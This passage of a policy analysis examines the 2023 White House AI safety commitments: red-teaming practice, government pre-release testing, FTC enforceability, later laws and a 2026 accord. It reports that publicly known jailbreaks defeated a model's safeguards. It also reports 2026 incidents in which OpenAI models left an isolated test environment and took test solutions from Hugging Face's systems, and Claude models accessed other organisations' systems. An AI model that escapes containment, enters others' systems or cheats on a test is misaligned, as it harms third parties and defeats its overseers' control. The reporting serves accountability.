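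Reporters also have little reason to write about a company that tests a model properly and publishes its model card on time, so the reported cases can't be used to estimate how often companies kept their promises. That would require a list of every release in scope, with the dates of its tests and report, and nobody could make that list without first deciding what the scope clause means. Stein-Perlman, one of the more persistent critics, thought most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, though often weakly.

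A single case can disprove a general claim. In late 2024, Ben Buchanan said that companies had kept their promise to publish model cards. If he meant that the cards came out with the models, his claim was too broad, because GPT-4o's card took almost three months. Cases also expose disagreements about wording that wouldn't come up in a successful release. The difference between a fixed and a moving frontier was mostly theoretical until OpenAI declined to report on GPT-4.1.

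The companies' secrecy makes even this evidence incomplete. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, told Transformer that outsiders did not know the results of the companies' red-teaming or exactly what they were testing for. A company could therefore have done far better or worse than its public record suggests.

### Testing by government institutes

The clearest evidence that outsiders tested models before release comes from agreements OpenAI and Anthropic made in August 2024 to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute and its British counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release for biological and cyber capabilities and for skill at developing software and AI. They published joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and on o1 in December.

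According to the report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the American testers used publicly known jailbreaks and in most cases got answers that the safeguards should have blocked. Anthropic still released the model, which the 2023 commitments allowed.

The Trump administration kept the arrangement when it turned the institute into CAISI. A spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under updated memoranda (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). On 5 May 2026, CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* attributes the new terms to directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan, and does not mention the 2023 commitments.

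Government testers get much better access than the contestants at DEF CON had. According to NIST, developers frequently give CAISI access to versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements also allow tests in classified environments, where officials can ask a model questions about weapons that they would not ask on a company's own computers.

The public learns much less than the testers do. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, but NIST did not list the models or the results. The total may include evaluations of models outside the agreements, since CAISI published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models in 2025.

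CyberScoop reported that, according to OpenAI and Anthropic, government researchers had found previously unknown vulnerabilities and attack techniques in their systems. In September 2025 OpenAI said it had fixed, within one business day, two security flaws that CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a web browser. This is good evidence that outside testing can make a product safer, and it concerns the tool use that companies had promised to examine in 2023. But OpenAI decided what to disclose, and a company is more likely to publicise a flaw that it fixed quickly.

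The British institute also supported a public competition in 2025, run by the security company Gray Swan, in which people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI models to break their rules. Every model failed many times on every type of forbidden behaviour. The organisers kept the models anonymous, so the results have the same limitation as those from DEF CON.

| Signatories among the first fifteen | Public record of government testing before release |
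|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI | Agreements since 2024, with joint reports on named models |
| Google | Early access for the British institute to some Gemini models; an agreement with CAISI since May 2026 |
| Microsoft | An agreement with CAISI since May 2026; no published result for a named model |
| Adobe, Amazon, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | None known |

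For eleven of the fifteen companies, including all eight September signatories, there is therefore no public report of a government institute testing a model before release. CAISI could have tested some of their models without saying so, and other outsiders may have tested them. Palantir and Scale AI had little for an institute to test, and Inflection largely stopped competing at the frontier in 2024. The lack of reports matters more for Meta and Amazon, because both kept developing large general-purpose models. Institutes can test Meta's openly published models without its help, but only once the public can download them.

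Salesforce signed the commitments in September. Its *Red Teaming xGen Text Generation Model for Safety* describes a test in which testers could change the model's default instructions, work anonymously and compete for prizes. Testers reported whether their own attacks had succeeded, and Salesforce calculated the success rate from those reports. They had more freedom than a public chat window would give them, but Salesforce still controlled the rules and the results.

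A new federal programme may widen the group. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary framework that lets the government test the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the period was originally 90 days. It quoted David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, welcoming the change because companies could comply without delaying releases. Thirty days is still about four times as long as OpenAI's team had for testing GPT-4o.

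Nvidia, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google met with officials in August to discuss the framework, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Nvidia is the only September 2023 signatory named. The White House announced no agreements afterwards, and the standards for the tests are classified. Only the participating companies will see the details, according to AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. Outsiders may learn that a company took part but will not be able to tell whether its model did well.

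### Tests that reached real organisations

In 2026, safety evaluations caused harm outside the companies running them. OpenAI disclosed in July that two of its models had left an isolated test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems, where they obtained solutions to the test. Anthropic then reviewed its own evaluations and found three incidents since April in which Claude models had accessed the systems of three other organisations, according to PYMNTS's *White House Tests AI Hackers, Skips Open Models*.

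Both companies were doing a kind of testing they had promised in 2023, when they agreed to examine cyber capabilities and the effects of connecting models to tools. A realistic test of either gives a model tools and something to attack, so these tests become more dangerous as models improve. Neither the July nor the September text specifies how to contain a test, or requires companies to isolate the test environment, monitor the model while it runs, or warn an organisation whose systems it has entered. The commitment on model weights covers theft and insider threats, but a model can break into another company's network without anyone having stolen its weights.

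The incidents therefore did not violate the 2023 commitments, although they are hard to reconcile with the stated aim of safe and secure AI. OpenAI's own policy may have been stricter. Safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the models might have reached a risk category at which the company was supposed to pause their development, and the White House commitments contain no such threshold.

Anthropic found its three incidents because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look, which is roughly what the commitment on sharing information about risks was meant to achieve. But the warning came through a public announcement, and the earliest of Anthropic's incidents had gone unreported for about three months. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that, by August, Republican attorneys general from 15 states had told OpenAI that it might have broken the law and must keep its records of the incidents,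 and that Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester had written to both companies for more information about their security practices.

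## Whether the pledges could be enforced and whether they still apply

Anyone who wanted to enforce the 2023 commitments would have to rely on general laws, above all the federal ban on deceptive business practices. The commitments are not a contract in any ordinary sense, because the government gave the companies nothing in return for their promises. They are not a regulation either, because no agency issued them under powers granted by Congress. Neither text of the commitments names a monitor, sets a penalty or gives anyone a right to complain.

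### A broken promise as a deceptive practice

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection agency, can enforce it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned in a client note, *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, that a signatory that broke its word could face a Section 5 case. The FTC had treated broken public promises as violations before, and had said it would watch what generative AI companies told the public. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023), published four days after the announcement, argued that the FTC could enforce the pledges.

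There are precedents in other fields. In 2000 the FTC sued Toysmart, a bankrupt online toy shop that had promised never to share its customers' personal data and then tried to sell that data.

Under a policy statement that the FTC adopted in 1983, a deception case has three elements:

- The company made a claim, left something out or did something that was likely to mislead consumers.
- Consumers who understood it that way were acting reasonably in the circumstances.
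- The point was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what people bought or how they used it.

The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive or that anyone lost money.

If a July signatory released a model that was clearly in scope and that no outsider had tested, the FTC would first have to identify a claim the company had made. This would be easier if the company had repeated the pledge in its own name, as OpenAI did by posting the full July text in *Moving AI governance forward*. The company could reply that in 2023 it had intended to commission outside tests and that it later changed its plans, which would not make the original promise a lie. The FTC could answer that the promise kept misleading people for as long as the company left it in place and did something else.

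On the second element, the FTC judges the overall impression a claim makes on ordinary people, and fine print does not normally correct a misleading headline. The companies promised "internal and external red-teaming" in the heading, so the weaker paragraph underneath might not protect a company that did no external testing. If a claim has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the company is responsible for the false one.

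It is uncertain whether the pledges would count as material, meaning likely to affect buyers' choices. The FTC presumes that express claims and claims about safety are material. A company could still argue that few people choose a chatbot because a virologist has tested it, and that it made the promise to the government rather than to customers. It might also argue that the pledge was political speech, which the First Amendment protects much more strongly than advertising. Courts have not settled how to distinguish the two. In 2002 California's Supreme Court allowed a lawsuit against Nike over its public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories, because it considered them commercial speech. The US Supreme Court took up the case but dismissed it in 2003 without deciding the question.

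A claim would fail for vagueness if the company's conduct fit every reasonable reading of the promise, or if the promise was too general to be true or false. Most of the plausible complaints about red-teaming have one of these weaknesses, because the pledges leave so many terms undefined.

| What the company does | Prospects of a deception claim based on the pledge |
|---|---|
| Releases a model that is clearly in scope with no outside testing | Fairly good, if the FTC can show that the promise mattered to customers |
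| Gives testers one week, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o | Poor, because the text sets no minimum period |
| Hires one consultant whom it selects and pays | Poor, because the text does not define "independent" |
| Tests hacking ability but not self-replication, as Meta did | Uncertain, because the company can argue that this was "significant attention" |
| Finds a serious danger and releases the model anyway | Poor, because the text does not require the company to hold the model back |
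| Releases a model better than GPT-4 but behind the current leaders | Uncertain for a July signatory, because the scope clause may not cover the model |

A company that falsely stated in a model card that outsiders had tested a particular model would be much more likely to face an FTC case than any company in the table. But the FTC would base that case on the model card, not the commitments, so it could also bring one against a developer that had never signed them.

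Even if the FTC won a case, it could usually order the company to stop but not fine it for a first violation of this kind. A company that then broke the order could be fined more than $50,000 per violation. An order could also turn a vague promise into a specific duty, for example by requiring outside tests before each release.

### Who has invoked the commitments

No regulator or court is known to have enforced the 2023 commitments or ruled that a company broke them. The clearest attempts to hold companies to them were letters from members of Congress.

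Senator Mark Warner wrote in August 2023 to the seven July signatories and to six companies that had not signed, according to The Record's *Senator calls on Google, OpenAI and others to commit to AI safeguards*. In the letter, which his office published, he welcomed the commitments, saying they covered much of what he had asked for in April. He was more worried about the models the commitments left out, since less capable models were also open to misuse and theft. He asked companies to promise more, but did not accuse any of them of breaking a promise.

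Brian Schatz and four other senators came closer to an inspection when they wrote to OpenAI in the summer of 2024. In the text released by the Office of Senator Schatz (2024), they wrote that the public had to be able to trust, among other things, the company's "fidelity to its public promises", and they described the White House commitments as a step towards that trust. They asked OpenAI to document how it was meeting the commitments and to say whether independent experts would test its systems before release, according to CDO Magazine's *US Senators Seek Clarification from OpenAI on AI Safety and Employment Practices*. OpenAI replied before the 13 August deadline, saying that it was dedicated to preventing harm and that employees had ways to raise concerns, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says 'Dedicated' to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). The senators could not compel a fuller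 answer, because a subpoena requires a committee.

The FTC has received at least one broad complaint about OpenAI's conduct. EPIC's *In re OpenAI* (2024) alleged unfair and deceptive trade practices and cited Biden's executive order on AI. The complaint led to no public FTC action.

The FTC opened a much larger inquiry two years later, after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes it as an investigation of potentially unfair or deceptive practices. According to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026), the FTC confirmed on 30 September that the inquiry covered the whole industry, including OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, which both companies had used to analyse incidents. On 14 October it sent the two developers demands,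 each more than 50 pages long, for documents on incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. By early November it had taken no formal action against either company.

The request for marketing material would fit a deception case, in which the FTC would need to compare the companies' claims with their conduct. The agency has not said that it is relying on the 2023 commitments, and it may not need them. Even if a company has made no promise, a practice can be unfair under Section 5 if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also rejected the idea that the systems had acted on their own. He said the logs showed that they had followed instructions, which would make it harder for a developer to disclaim responsibility.

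State attorneys general enforce their own laws against deception. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI and Sam Altman, filed on 1 June, involves a different promise that OpenAI made in 2023, to devote 20 per cent of its computing power over four years to controlling AI more intelligent than humans. Florida alleges that the company provided only 1 or 2 per cent, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. If the state can obtain the records, a court can compare the promised share with the actual one, but it can't test the red-teaming pledge this way because that pledge contains no number.

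Private plaintiffs must also show that they were injured themselves. Tamlyn Hunt, a Hawaii resident, sued OpenAI over its safety commitments. In June 2025, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that he had not alleged a sufficient injury and that public nuisance law did not cover "potential and abstract harm" (MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025)). People whom an AI system has harmed would meet the injury requirement, and they might use the pledge as evidence of what a careful developer does, even though it isn't binding in itself. The law firm Arnold & Porter, discussing a later pledge in *What's In A Name?* (2026), writes that voluntary commitments can shape expectations of reasonable conduct over time, including for companies that did not sign.

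### When the commitments end

In both texts, the companies use the same words to say they "intend" the commitments to remain in effect "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". Neither text includes an end date or a procedure for withdrawing.

The sentence does not specify whose regulations count, how many of the eight subjects they must cover, or whether rules that bind four companies also release the other twelve. It is also only a statement of intention. If a company announced tomorrow that it no longer followed the commitments, it would be hard to identify a legal duty it had breached. The announcement would even reduce the company's exposure to a deception claim, because customers could no longer say the promise had misled them.

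Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 was the first measure that might have replaced the pledges. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation, to require companies developing very large models to tell the government how they protected their model weights and to share the results of their red-teaming. Until NIST issued guidance on testing, they had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events, and self-replication. ITPro Today's *Senate Democrats Demand OpenAI Detail Efforts To Make Its AI Safe* accurately summarised this as a duty to share test results, though the order did not require companies to run any tests.

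The Biden administration evidently thought the commitments still applied after the order, because it celebrated Apple's signature nine months later. OpenAI also cited them in July 2024 when it defended its testing of GPT-4o. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule in September 2024 that would have required quarterly reports, but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The revocation removed the closest thing to a federal regulation on the same subject, but it did not cancel the commitments, since the order had not created them.

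Three later laws address some of the same issues as the pledges. They apply mainly to models trained with more than a set number of computing operations, and governments have not published complete lists of the companies covered, so the last column in this table is partly inferred.

| Measure | In force | Does it cover red-teaming? | Signatories it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 to January 2025 | Only the reporting of results | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; few if any released models had reached that level before the revocation |
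| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Partly. Large developers must publish and follow a plan for assessing catastrophic risks, summarise the results, and disclose how far outsiders took part | Anthropic, and very probably Google, Meta and OpenAI; Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia if they train models above 10²⁶ operations |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Partly, on much the same lines as SB 53 | Much the same companies as SB 53 |
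| EU rules for general-purpose models | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Yes. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must conduct and document adversarial testing | Very probably Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI; possibly others, because the threshold is 10²⁵ operations |

SB 53 requires a company to disclose whether outsiders assessed a model but not to invite any, so a developer could comply by truthfully reporting that none took part. That would not satisfy the heading of the 2023 red-teaming pledge. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes bias and discrimination, one of the five areas in that pledge. The RAISE Act cannot have ended any of the pledges yet, because it has not come into force.

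The European rules match the testing commitment most closely, and a regulator can enforce them. In October 2026, the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the summer's incidents. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, citing Bloomberg, reported that formal investigations could begin in December or January and could lead to fines of up to 3 per cent of annual sales. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The law has exemptions for research, but Bloomberg's anonymous sources thought the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risk.

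If "regulations" includes foreign and state law, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI can argue that their red-teaming pledge has expired, at least where the new rules cover the same models and risks. But it seems more natural to read the word as meaning only federal regulations, because the companies made the pledge to the American president, whose administration promised federal legislation to follow it. No federal regulation on red-teaming was in force by December 2026, so on this reading the commitments still apply to all sixteen companies. They matter most, at least on paper, for companies that no later law covers, such as Salesforce, Adobe and probably Cohere.

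### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The name reflects an order Trump signed the same day telling federal agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had signed the 2023 commitments in July of that year and Nvidia in September, but xAI had not signed them. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* noted that Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Alex Karp of Palantir and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended without signing. All three companies had made the 2023 commitments.

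The accord calls for four "layers of controls and audits" at developers of frontier models (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). Each developer monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it independently, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports.

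| Subject | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Role of outsiders | Independent experts contribute to testing models | An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the company's controls work |
| Oversight within the company | No provision | An internal team and an independent board committee |
| Stage covered | Major public releases of models in scope | Training and deployment |
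| Risks named | Biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyber capabilities, tool use, self-replication, bias | Cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats, hacking or unintended access by the model |
| Public reports | For significant new releases in scope | Not among the four layers |
| Penalty | None | None |

The accord does not replace the promise of external red-teaming, because an auditor can confirm that a company's monitoring works without attacking the model. But it applies during training as well as after release, so it covers tests like those that went wrong in the summer of 2026, which the 2023 texts largely missed. The auditor is also a stronger check than the 2023 experts in one respect, because the board committee must make sure the company fixes the problems it learns about. However, the companies choose their own auditors, and, as Business Standard's *US AI accord*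 pointed out, the accord sets no common testing method.

In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the committee that screens foreign investment for security risks compared Trump's accord with the 2023 commitments. The law required the agreements his team negotiated to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. He judged the accord less detailed and objected to its statement that the companies "believe" each company "should" adopt the controls, which nobody can prove false. He was right about that sentence, but the accord also states that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". The 2023 texts are still firmer because they use the language of commitment throughout.

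Other critics focused on the lack of consequences. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, said the accord let companies define safety on their own terms, according to Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. Wheeler (2026) made much the same objection for the Brookings Institution in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*. Lina Khan called self-regulation by large technology companies "a proven failure" in ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). Khan led the FTC when the companies made the 2023 commitments, and the agency brought no known case over them in her remaining sixteen months.

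The accord is voluntary, so it does not end the 2023 commitments under their duration clause. It also refers to future regulation, though more tentatively, stating that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time.

The administration has done more to follow up than the companies' critics expected. In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", with Ferguson as a vice chair, to consider how existing liability law applies to AI companies. According to Infobae, it told all AI companies to report safety incidents immediately, though it is unclear what legal authority supports that instruction. On 3 December officials met representatives of the signatories, with SpaceX representing xAI, which it owns. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates they set:

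- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards in place. The companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same day to review compliance.

None of these steps carries a penalty, and the last is only an aim, but they are much easier to check than the red-teaming pledge. For example, a signatory without an external auditor on 1 January 2027 will have missed a published deadline.
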